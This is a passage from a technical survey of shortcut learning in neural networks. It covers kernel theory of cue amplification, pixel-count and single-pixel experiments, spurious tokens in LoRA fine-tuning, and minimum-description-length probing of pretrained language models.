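Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the network relies more on the cue with the larger product of amplification and class mean. If the cues are equally predictive, it relies more on the more amplified one. It can rely more on the less predictive cue if that cue's amplification makes up for its smaller mean.

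A core cue with a predictivity of 90% has a class mean of 1.28, and a shortcut with 85% has a class mean of 1.04. The shortcut should therefore win once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the core cue. The table gives the threshold for other shortcuts, with the core cue still at 90%.

| Shortcut predictivity | Class mean | Amplification ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
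| 90% | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 2.44 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.06 |
| 51% | 0.025 | 51 |

The experiment on depth used a shortcut at 85% and a ratio of 64, about 52 times the threshold. Its result agrees with the theory on the direction of the bias there, but a test so far above the threshold can't show whether the threshold is in the right place. Testing that would require closely spaced ratios between 1 and 2, where the formula predicts a change from the core cue to the shortcut.

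### What the approximations leave out

The last row of the table is hard to believe. By the formula, a network would rely more on a cue that is right 51% of the time than on one that is right 90% of the time if the amplification ratio were above 51. The formula gives this result because the analysis removes the spread within each class. Without spread, even a cue with a mean of 0.025 separates the classes perfectly, because all positive examples have the value 0.025 and all negative ones have −0.025.

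In this limit, doubling a cue's amplification produces the same data as doubling its class mean. The formula contains only their product, so it does not separate availability from predictivity. Hermann and colleagues criticise an earlier theory for mixing the two in its notion of a cue's "strength", but the product in their own result also mixes them. The threshold of 1.24 depends on translating class means into predictivities, which assumes that each cue has a variance of 1.

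The result for linear networks also needs care. Written in terms of the original cues, the single eigenfunction is proportional to

$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s z_s + \alpha_c^2\mu_c z_c$$

With a ratio of 64, this function follows the shortcut on almost every input where the cues conflict. A linear network that computed it would fail a conflict test badly but would still be unbiased under the theorem, which is about how the output responds to further changes in amplification. The linear networks in the experiments did well instead because the data had real spread, which makes the best linear fit unique, and that fit cancels the amplification.

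The ReLU result depends on a tiny effect. Expanding the formula for $\gamma$ shows that a 10% increase in one cue's amplification changes the alignment by less than one part in ten trillion. The size of the ninth-derivative gap also doesn't predict the size of the bias. The gap is largest when one cue's product of amplification and mean is about 1.4 times the other's. At a ratio of 64 with a shortcut at 85%, the gap is about 40 billion times smaller, yet networks in the experiments were still clearly biased. We can therefore use the formula at most to predict which cue a network favours, not by how much.

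Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by simulation. They fitted the quadratic kernel, and then the exact ReLU kernel, to 50 training samples with some spread, and the direction of the bias followed the same trend as the formula. This is good evidence that the quadratic approximation changes the result little, but weaker evidence that the formula holds when the classes have spread. The standard deviation was only 0.01, while the class means were between 0.1 and 10, so the means were at least ten standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes and each cue predicted the label almost perfectly. In the main experiments, the core mean was 1.28 standard deviations from the midpoint.

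The theory also covers only one hidden layer and unlimited width, so it does not explain why deeper networks had a larger bias.

Lim and colleagues call the assumption of small spread "somewhat risky", since real datasets are scattered, and analyse linear networks without it. Their data form clusters, with large clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label and small ones where it does not. If the centres of the clusters are perpendicular to one another, a linear network trained on squared error gives the direction of cluster $k$ a coefficient of size

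$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance. Suppose two clusters have centres at distance 1 from the origin and contain 95% and 5% of the data. With a variance of 0.5, their coefficients are about 0.66 and 0.09. With a variance of 0.0001, both are almost exactly 1. The small-spread assumption therefore hides the influence of the majority.

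This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are close to optimal, because these coefficients are the best linear fit to the data. Shortcut bias is defined as an excess over the optimum, so a network with these coefficients has no bias. But it still fails on the minority of examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Measured or stipulated

Predictivity has an exact definition that applies to any labelled cue in any dataset, but availability has no such definition. Paren, whose parity experiments adopt both terms, calls availability "much harder to uniquely define mathematically". Hermann and colleagues use the term "hypothesized availability" when they introduce amplification and nesting, then shorten it to "availability" for convenience.

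In the vector experiments, the researchers stipulate what makes a cue available. The results support the claim that amplification and nesting affect a cue's availability, but they do not provide a way to measure the availability of a cue found in existing data. Amplification and nesting also have no common unit, so we can't say how much amplification would make up for one extra layer of nesting.

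The difference matters when the data do not come from the generator. In tests on photographs of birds, Hermann and colleagues find that networks rely on the background more than its predictivity justifies, and conclude that the background is more available than the bird. This inference alone would be circular, but they then test it by manipulating the background, as they did with amplification.

### Availability as alignment with the kernel

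The availability score $A(K,g)$ of Lim and colleagues, described earlier, applies to any labelling of a dataset. In terms of the kernel's eigenvectors, it is

$$A(K,g) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}}\left\langle v_i, \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\rangle^2$$

Here $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the kernel table $K$, and $g$ is again the cue's list of labels. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the labels align with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues.

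In a very wide network, the training error along $v_i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, by the time the error along the first has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error along the second is still 63% of its starting value. The network therefore learns high-scoring cues early.

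Unlike amplification, this score can be used on cues the researcher did not build, and it puts different kinds of cue on one scale. Lim and colleagues compared the scores of a shortcut label and the true label on five datasets, using 500 randomly chosen training images. The gap in favour of the shortcut, averaged over five runs with a squared-error loss, was 0.083 for digits whose colour matched the label 95% of the time, 0.018 for birds on matching backgrounds and 0.026 for recognising blond hair. The gap for the birds varied by about 0.008 between runs, so it is small but probably real.

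In a fifth dataset, photographs of cats and dogs, the order of the scores reversed when the network's starting weights changed. Most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. In a network that started from random weights, the shortcut label based on fur colour scored higher than the true label, and the network depended on the shortcut. In a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label scored higher and the network relied more on the animal itself. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so availability depends on the starting weights as well as on the cue. Amplification is a property of the data, so a prediction based on it would have been the same for both networks.

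The score has weaknesses as an independent ranking of the cues because Lim and colleagues report the gaps at the 1,000th training step. The kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed during training, but the kernel of an ordinary network changes and tends to align with the labels. A high score after 1,000 steps may therefore partly reflect which cue the network has already learned to use. A score meant to predict that cue should be computed before training.

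The score also depends on predictivity. When Lim and colleagues strengthened the correlation between the shortcut and the true label, the shortcut's availability rose. Because the score mixes the two properties, we can't use it to determine how much of a network's preference comes from each.

In one test, the availability score ranked the cues in the wrong order. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller, which should favour the background, and trained a network from random weights. Its final answers were closer to the background labels than to the true ones, but the background labels had consistently lower availability. The researchers found that the network at first classified every bird as a land bird, because land birds made up most of the training set. The true labels matched that constant answer more often than the background labels did, so they scored higher. The network came to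 rely on the background only later, and the score did not reflect this shift.

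## Counting the pixels or tokens that carry a cue

The ranking method that takes the least computation is to count how many pixels of an image, or tokens of a text (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), carry each cue. Researchers then predict that the network will adopt the cue with the higher count. This method requires only the data, whereas a kernel score requires a network and changes as the network trains.

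### Why a larger cue might win

The count plays the same role in ordinary data as amplification does in the synthetic data, because a cue that fills more of the image repeats the same evidence in more places. By the square-root rule for copied values, a cue that covers four times as many pixels gives a signal about twice as strong.

Each weight changes during training in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so weights that receive a strong signal grow faster. The network may fit the labels with them before the weights on a weaker signal have changed much. Convolutional networks add to this advantage. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, applies the same small filters across the whole image and averages the results before its last layer. If a filter responds to red, a large red object raises that average more than a small one does.

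### Objects of different sizes

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested the prediction with ten cues on a black background: three shapes, three textures, and circles in four colours. Each class paired two cues. For example, every image in one class might show a plus sign and a red circle. Each dataset had five classes and used every cue once, and nine datasets covered all 45 pairs. After training a ResNet-18 on each dataset, they showed it pairs of cues from different classes and recorded which class it predicted.

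The researchers made one shape, one colour and one texture large, another of each small, and the remaining four cues medium-sized. The networks preferred the large cues, and preference rose roughly linearly with the number of pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small cues, the preferences reversed. They observed no preference for colour, shape or texture as such once the pixel counts matched.

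That seems to conflict with the Trifeature experiments, in which networks relied on colour more than shape and on shape more than texture. But Wolff and Wolff gave each cue its own object, while a Trifeature image has a single object with all three cues.

Other properties also changed the preference when the pixel count stayed fixed. Networks relied less on the blue circle when its hue varied more from image to image, and when it appeared in fewer images of its class. Shifting its hue towards green lowered the preference for both the blue and the green circle. Wolff and Wolff summarise their results as

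$$\text{preference} = \text{signal} - \text{noise}$$

where signal is the pixel count and noise combines variation in the cue, its overlap with other cues and its lack of predictivity. The formula has no weights or common units, so it can't predict how many extra pixels would make up for a more variable hue. Even so, it already concedes that a pixel count ranks cues only when they are equally easy to recognise.

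Hermann and colleagues combined the size manipulation with their control over predictivity. They drew the two numbers in their synthetic data as a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping in a 224 by 224 pixel image. The circle's colour represented the shortcut value and the square's colour the core value. The base area was 400 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and they made the circle up to five times larger. They trained ResNet-18 from random weights.

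When both colours had a predictivity of 90%, the shortcut bias grew with the circle's size. The researchers then fixed the circle at four times the base footprint and lowered its predictivity. The networks still had a shortcut bias, but they did not necessarily rely more on the circle than the square.

Both cues are colours, so the rules for reading them are about equally complex, and size seems a natural explanation for the difference. But size also changes which rule is easiest to compute. A network that averages colour over the whole image gives the larger circle four times the weight of the square without recognising either object. To rely mainly on the square, it has to tell squares from circles. Simplicity and signal strength would therefore predict the same result.

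Hermann and colleagues also treat a footprint ratio of 4 as an amplification ratio of 4, although by vector length it is closer to 2. The choice of ratio changes what their kernel formula predicts. If the core cue is 90% predictive, the model would prefer the shortcut when the shortcut's predictivity is above about 63% for a ratio of 4, or above about 74% for a ratio of 2.

### Backgrounds

In images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the texture takes up many more pixels than the shape because it covers the background as well as the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake reduced this advantage in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) by fading the background to white in six steps. They showed each network an anchor image, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. They counted a shape decision when the network's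 activations for the anchor were closer to those for the shape match than to those for the texture match.

Every network made more shape decisions as the background faded, but by different amounts. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose shape 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time with a white one. Vision transformers reached 70% to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels reached nearly 100%. All of them received the same pixels, so the pixel count predicted the direction of the change but not which cue a given network would favour.

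Wolff and Wolff made a similar change to the original images and scored the answers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in the usual way. Its share of shape answers rose from 21.4% to 66.3% when they masked the background, and to 87.7% when they also halved the object's size. They suggest that size matters because texture fills an area while shape depends on an outline. Halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of its textured area but half of its outline. At a quarter of the original size, the share of shape answers was 89.1%, but the network's answer matched one of the two cues in only 42.7% of images, down from 65.8% for the unmodified images.

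These tests change only the images that a trained network sees, so they measure how strongly it responds to cues it has already learned. Changes in training can alter which cue a network learns without changing the area a cue covers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) varied the sharpness, contrast and colour of training images to imitate a child's developing vision. Changing contrast sensitivity alone gave networks as strong a shape bias as changing all three.

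Hermann and colleagues did change footprints during training, using Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. They then measured accuracy on photographs in which bird and background disagreed. If the background is right 90% of the time and the two cues err independently, the bird is right 11 times as often as the background when they disagree, so a good classifier would always follow the bird.

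The researchers enlarged the bird, which also covered more of the background. In another test, they put the bird at the centre of a three-by-three grid and removed one to eight of the surrounding squares. Both changes raised accuracy on the conflicting photographs. Consistent with this, maps of the image regions that influenced the answer showed that a network trained on birds at a size of 40% mainly used the background, while one trained at 80% mainly used the bird.

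Removing squares shrinks the background, but it can also remove the trees or waves that identify it, making it a less reliable guide to the label. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having fewer background pixels from the effect of having a less informative background. Turning the background grey, blurring its fine detail and adding noise to it also made the networks rely more on the bird, without changing the number of background pixels. The number of pixels is one of several properties that made the background easy to use.

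### A single diagnostic pixel

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, found that a cue occupying one pixel can win, which should almost never happen if footprint determined availability. They enlarged photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten object classes, to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The pixel's position and colour varied slightly around values that depended on the class. They trained a 16-layer network (VGG-16) and a 101-layer ResNet, both pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs.

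Both networks were almost perfectly accurate on new images that had their class's pixel. When the researchers gave each class another class's pixel, accuracy fell to chance or below, because the networks classified the images by that pixel. Without the class pixel, VGG-16 scored close to chance and the ResNet somewhat better.

VGG-16 relied on the pixel even after learning to classify the objects without it. The researchers first trained the network on unmodified photographs to nearly 90% accuracy, then continued training with the pixel added. Accuracy fell to 0% on images with swapped pixels and to nearly chance on images with none. In another test, they added the pixel to only 90% of the training images. VGG-16 then correctly classified about 70% of images without the pixel, compared with around 90% for a network that had never seen one.

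The pixel covers a tiny part of the image, but it looks almost the same in every image of its class, while photographs of aeroplanes vary in angle, size and background. In Wolff and Wolff's terms, the pixel has a weak signal and very little noise. It may also have been the more predictive cue in practice, since it gave almost perfect accuracy and the objects gave about 90%. The result shows that a small cue can be available, but it does not show what would happen if a pixel and an object gave equal accuracy.

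Whether a network can use the pixel also depends on the network's first layer. Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed filters that respond to edges and bars, as cells in the early visual cortex do, and used the original images of 32 by 32 pixels. When the filters responded to patterns at least four or five pixels wide, the network's answers no longer depended on the pixel. The cue still occupied one pixel, but the filters blurred it into its surroundings. The filters also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from around 95% to around 70%.

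### Spurious tokens in fine-tuning data

A text version of the single-pixel test inserts a token that has nothing to do with the task into the examples of one class. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, did this while adapting pretrained language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the model's original weights $W$ unchanged and trains a correction, so that the model uses

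$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is called the rank, and a lower rank allows fewer independent changes to the model.

In one test on film reviews, they added a single date at a random position in every negative training review. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, and the model labelled 24,686 of them negative. When they instead added the date to the positive training reviews, the model labelled 24,488 positive. A model trained without dates split the same reviews 14,003 to 10,997. As with the pixel, the date predicted the label perfectly in training and the rest of the text did not, so predictivity could explain much of this result.

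The researchers also varied the number of insertions (one, or 5% or 10% of the text's length), their type (dates, country names or HTML tags) and their position. For these comparisons, they report how much more accurate a model is on test texts with the insertions than on those without. The table gives this gap in percentage points for a model with 335 million parameters, trained on film reviews with insertions in half of the examples of one class.

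| Inserted item | Rank 1, one item | Rank 1, 10% of text | Rank 64, one item | Rank 64, 10% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 4.21 | 11.54 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Country name | 0.67 | 8.25 | 3.00 | 3.92 |
| HTML tag | 0.74 | 9.91 | 2.84 | 4.26 |

At rank 1, more insertions produced a larger gap for every type of item. At rank 64, going from one date to about 20 in a 200-word review hardly changed the gap. The date's position made little difference. With one date at rank 1, the gap was 4.14 points when the date was at the beginning of the text, 4.21 at the end and 4.24 at a random position.

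Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that "Token Location and Type Don't Matter". Their figures support this for location but not for type, since at rank 1 a single date had about six times the effect of a single country name. The likely reason is that dates written as 2014-09-25 are rare in film reviews, whereas reviewers do mention countries, and the reviews in this dataset already contain HTML line breaks. Suppose that a fifth of all reviews already mention a country and none contain such a date. After the researchers add a country name to half of the positive reviews, 60% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones contain one. A country name then indicates the right class only 75% of the time, while a date added in the same way indicates it every time.

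The comparison between types therefore mixes distinctiveness with predictivity. Length also varies, because most language models split a date into several tokens, and an "HTML token" can be a pair of tags. Comparing different counts of the same item is cleaner. Among dates alone, the count predicted reliance well at rank 1 and barely at rank 64.

Even that comparison is limited, because the gap can't exceed the model's error rate without the insertion. A model that already gets 95% of reviews right can gain at most five points, however heavily it relies on the date. This limit may hide an effect of count at rank 64, and may also explain why a model with 8 billion parameters showed a gap of less than one point on the film reviews. Longer training also narrowed the gap. For a smaller model at rank 1, with dates making up 10% of the text, it fell from 20.14 points after 500 training steps to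 5.27 after 30,000, probably because the model learned the dates early and then improved at reading the reviews.

Other work on planted tokens also suggests that rarity matters. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that one or two insertions were enough to attack models that read sequences of events when the inserted token was rare. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) gives a method for choosing words that will act as spurious cues. The method looks for words strongly associated with one label but rare overall, such as the director's name "Nolan" in film reviews, and does not rank them by how much of the text they fill.

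### What a count leaves out

Counting works best for comparing versions of the same cue. A larger red circle scores higher than a smaller one, and Lim and colleagues' availability score rose as they enlarged a patch in the corner of an image. Counting is less useful for comparing colour with shape, a comparison required in the card-sorting experiment. In dSprites, the same pixels carry an object's colour, scale, shape and orientation, so a simple count gives all four cues the same score. However, the networks needed to learn them differed greatly in size.

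Counting only the outline for shape would give 76 pixels instead of 400 for a filled square of 20 by 20 pixels. Colour would then rank above shape, which matches the networks' behaviour. But deciding that shape lies in the outline requires a theory of how a network recognises shapes, so the count would no longer be a simple property of the data.

Experiments with constructed cues show the limits of counting more clearly. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the linear cue, although the harder cues made up 49 of the 50 numbers in each input. In Paren's experiments, longer parity cues occupied more of the input and were harder to learn.

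The effect of a larger count depends on whether the counted parts repeat the same information. Every pixel of a red circle shows that the circle is red, so extra pixels strengthen the signal. The bits of a parity cue are useful only in combination, so extra bits require more computation without strengthening the signal.

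## Minimum-description-length probing before fine-tuning a language model

To rank cues that lie in the structure of a sentence by complexity, researchers measure how many labelled examples a model needs before it recognises each cue, and convert the result into bits. Counting tokens can't rank these cues, because sentences such as "The lawyer followed the judge" and "The judge followed the lawyer" contain the same words and differ only in who followed whom.

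The measure became relevant to shortcuts because a pretrained language model can rely on a weak cue after fine-tuning even though it also encodes a better one. Pretraining teaches a network to predict words in a large body of text, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. After researchers fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, it accepted that "The lawyer followed the judge" implies "The judge followed the lawyer". It relied on the overlap in words, although 10% of the training pairs with that overlap had a different label. Yet a classifier could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a network would use the weaker cue in such cases.

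### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a cue from a model's activations. The linear decoders used on image networks are the simplest kind of probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) argue that a probe's accuracy is an inadequate measure of what the model encodes, and give two kinds of evidence.

A probe can score highly even on meaningless labels. Researchers gave every word a random part of speech, such as noun or verb, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a useful measure should score them well below the real ones. But on the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, a probe predicted 96.3% of the random tags correctly and only 93.7% of the real ones. That layer represents each word without its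 context, so the probe could memorise which tag went with which word.

Probe accuracy can also differ little between trained and untrained networks. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, the probe's accuracy on real parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. Previous studies had found larger differences by shrinking the probe or giving it less training data, but the result then depends on how far the researcher shrinks the probe or cuts the data. Voita and Titov instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

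### Sending the labels in blocks

A hypothetical sender has a set of inputs with their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. Both can run the language model, so both have its activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible.

If a sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, 0.97 takes about 0.04 bits, and 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits, so a confident mistake adds many bits. The average number of bits per label is the probe's loss.

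At the start the receiver has no trained probe. In the online code, the sender therefore transmits a first small block of labels at full price, 1 bit each if there are two classes. Both sides then train the same probe on this block, from the same random seed, and use it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The sender never has to transmit the probe's weights, because the receiver can reproduce them. The total length is

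$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $t_1,\dots,t_S$ are the points at which the blocks end, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

The table uses invented figures for two cues, each with 1,024 binary labels. The probe learns the easy cue from few examples but needs more to learn the hard cue.

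| Labels sent | Loss, easy cue | Bits, easy cue | Loss, hard cue | Bits, hard cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 65–128 | 0.5 | 32 | 0.95 | 60.8 |
| 129–256 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 0.8 | 102.4 |
| 257–512 | 0.1 | 25.6 | 0.5 | 128 |
| 513–1,024 | 0.05 | 25.6 | 0.3 | 153.6 |
| Total | | 172.8 | | 508.8 |

Encoding the labels takes 1,024 bits without a probe. With one, it takes about 173 bits for the easy cue and 509 for the hard cue, which are compression factors of 5.9 and 2.0. If the hard cue's final loss had been 0.05, like the easy cue's, its code would still have taken about 381 bits. Two probes with the same final loss can therefore have very different description lengths.

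A cue with a short code is highly extractable. The measured code length is only an upper limit on the minimum, because a better probe or training procedure might compress the labels further.

On ELMo's lowest layer, the real part-of-speech tags took 173,000 bits to encode and the random tags took 302,000, although the probe was more accurate on the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The code for the real tags was also 53% longer when ELMo's weights were random than when they were trained, while accuracy differed by about two points. A second code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly, gave similar results.

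### Toy sequences with graded difficulty

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, used description length to measure the complexity of cues in artificial data. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The shortcut cue was always the presence of the number 2. The core cue, which determined the label, was one of four patterns, ranging from the presence of the number 1 to a pair of identical neighbours anywhere in the sequence. The classifier was a small recurrent network.

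Lovering and colleagues later used the same four patterns with a similar network. Both studies measured the code length for 200,000 labels. The table gives these lengths in thousands of bits.

| Core cue | Jha and colleagues | Lovering and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 80 | 176 |
| First number equals last | 120 | 398 |
| Identical neighbours anywhere | 250 | 242 |

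Sending the labels without a probe would take 200,000 bits, so three of the codes are longer than the uncompressed labels. Lovering and colleagues explain that the probes overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident mistakes on later ones. The two studies also put the last two cues in opposite orders. The networks differed in details such as the activation function, and neither article examines the reversal.

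The training data began with equal numbers of sequences that had both cues (labelled 1) and neither (labelled 0). Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 examples with only the shortcut cue, and up to 100,000 with only the core cue. When the core cue was the presence of a 1 in the sequence, the network learned the right rule even with a single shortcut-only example for every 10,000 examples with both cues. When the core cue was a pair of identical neighbours, the network generally failed to rely on it even when shortcut-only examples were as common as examples with both cues. It did better when the training data also contained very many core-only examples.

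Giving up the shortcut and adopting the core cue were separate steps. Shortcut-only examples clearly raised accuracy on new shortcut-only inputs but had no significant effect on inputs with only the core cue. Adding up to about 2,000 core-only examples, or 1% of the data, left accuracy on sequences with neither cue flat or lowered it. Jha and colleagues interpret this as the network moving from "no 2 means 0" towards "no 2 means 1", which is still a rule about the shortcut.

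Lovering and colleagues found a similar link between how difficult a cue is and how much a network relies on it. The network that had to detect a 1 made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples, about 200, contained the shortcut alone, but the network that had to compare the first and last numbers still failed when a large share of its examples did. Each study thus reports a failure on the cue with the longest code for its own network, which is some evidence that code length reflects the particular network being tested.

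The experiment mainly compares one easy core cue with three very hard ones, so its scale is less graded than it looks. The shortcut's code was about 400 bits long, and the ratio of its length to the core cue's was 1.26 for the easiest core cue and between 0.001 and 0.002 for the other three. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more cues with wider variation would have helped.

### Separating and recombining grammatical cues

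In their main experiment, Lovering and colleagues wrote simple grammars that generate English sentences and fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The core cue was whether a sentence followed a particular rule, and the shortcut was a surface property that they made coincide with the grammatical label.

The experiments used three rules. A verb has to agree with its subject. Words like "ever" and "any" need a suitable context, such as a negation that governs them. A verb like "recognise" can lack its object only in constructions such as "I know what you recognised". The shortcuts included the sentence's length, its tense, the presence of particular words, whether nouns were singular, and whether the verb agreed with the nearest noun. Combining the rules with the shortcuts gave 20 pairs of cues.

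In one pair, the core cue is a correctly placed "ever" and the shortcut is the presence of a negation word.

| Group | Example | Negation word | "Ever" correctly placed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | yes | yes | grammatical |
| Shortcut only | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. | yes | no | ungrammatical |
| Neither cue | The student who was wrong ever resigned. | no | no | ungrammatical |

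Lovering and colleagues measured the shortcut's description length by training a classifier to distinguish shortcut-only sentences from sentences with neither cue. Both groups are ungrammatical, so they differ only in the shortcut. For the core cue, they trained a classifier to distinguish sentences with both cues from shortcut-only sentences. Both groups contain a negation word, so the classifier can't use it to tell them apart.

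Sentences with only the core cue would give a more direct measurement, but they are often hard to write. For example, "ever" needs a trigger in its context, and a model could memorise the triggers. In the toy data, where such examples are easy to produce, the two methods ranked the core cues in the same order, although for the hardest cue the direct method gave 607,000 bits and the other gave 398,000.

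For fine-tuning, the researchers recombined the cues. The basic training set had 2,000 sentences, half with both cues and half with neither, so each cue predicted the label perfectly. This makes it a diagonal training set. They then introduced shortcut-only sentences as 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data. These sentences have the shortcut but not its usual label, so a 10% share lowers the shortcut's predictivity to 90% and leaves the core cue's at 100%. They measured errors on new shortcut-only sentences, where the cues conflict.

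### How well relative description length predicted reliance

Relative description length is the shortcut's code length divided by the core cue's. A value above 1 means the core cue is easier to extract. For the pair in the table, BERT's code length was 46 bits for the shortcut (the negation word) and 225 for the core cue (the placement of "ever"), which gives 0.2.

Lovering and colleagues tested four transformer language models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and a recurrent network built on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. They kept only the pairs for which a model could recognise each cue on its own with at least 90% accuracy. For the transformers, 18 of the 20 pairs met this condition.

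They summarised each model's success on a pair by its F-score, averaged over all the training mixtures. The F-score balances false alarms against misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the order of the pairs by description length and their order by F-score, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

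| Model | Core cue's code alone | Shortcut's code alone | Relative description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| GloVe | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

For the four transformers, a longer code for the core cue went with worse results and a longer code for the shortcut went with better ones, as expected. The recurrent network learned only 11 of the 20 pairs, and usually only when half of its training sentences contained the shortcut without the core cue, so there was little variation to predict.

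Relative description length predicted the outcome better than either cue's description length alone for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, though for RoBERTa it was only slightly better than the shortcut's. For T5, the core cue's description length alone was a much better predictor than the relative measure. The evidence that the comparison between cues matters, and not just the difficulty of one of them, therefore varies with the model.

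The classifiers' accuracy, by contrast, had no predictive power, whether or not the researchers left out the pairs that a model could not learn. This partly answers the puzzle about BERT, since a model can encode the better cue accurately and still use the worse one if the worse one takes far fewer examples to learn.

The result most relevant to equally predictive cues comes from fine-tuning BERT and T5 without any shortcut-only sentences, so that nothing in the training data counted against the shortcut. When the core cue was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models still classified most shortcut-only test sentences correctly. When the shortcut was much easier to extract, they needed many shortcut-only training examples before they stopped using it.

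The strength of the correlations also depends on other analysis choices. Subtracting one code length from the other, instead of dividing, raised BERT's correlation from 0.79 to 0.96. In another analysis, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share of shortcut-only sentences at which a model scored almost perfectly. GPT-2's correlation with this share was weaker, at −0.29, and no longer significant. The sign is negative because models should need a smaller share when the core cue is relatively easy. The 20 pairs also share three grammatical rules and a handful of shortcuts, so they are probably not independent tests.

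The measure also resembles fine-tuning more than the word "probe" suggests. Voita and Titov freeze the language model and train only the probe, whereas Lovering and colleagues let every weight change. Their description length therefore reflects how quickly the whole model learns a cue, starting from the same pretrained weights as fine-tuning. Like the parameter counts, the ranking isn't circular, but it predicts only that a model will adopt the cue it learns from fewer examples, which need not be the cue with the shorter rule. Lovering and colleagues note that the correlations don't establish a cause. They suggest testing for one by making a core cue more extractable through extra training, then checking whether the model uses it more.

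They conclude that probing can measure a pretrained model's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise one way when the data allow several. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) starts from the criticism of ordinary probing and takes a similar view of what probes should measure.

### Debiasing can make a cue more extractable

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that models trained to ignore a shortcut usually encoded it more clearly than models without that training, so how easily a feature can be extracted from a model is not the same thing as how much the model uses it.

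They fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs, with and without methods that reduce reliance on known shortcuts. Each method uses a weak model that picks up the shortcut, and makes the main model concentrate on what the weak one misses. For example, debiased focal loss multiplies the main model's error on each example by

$$(1-p_b)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. If the weak model is already 90% sure of the right answer and $\gamma$ is 2, the example counts for only 1% of its normal weight.

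To test reliance on word overlap, Mendelson and Belinkov used sentence pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. To test extractability, they froze each fine-tuned model and trained a linear probe to detect word overlap. They report compression, the length of the code without a probe divided by the length with it, so higher values mean the cue is easier to extract.

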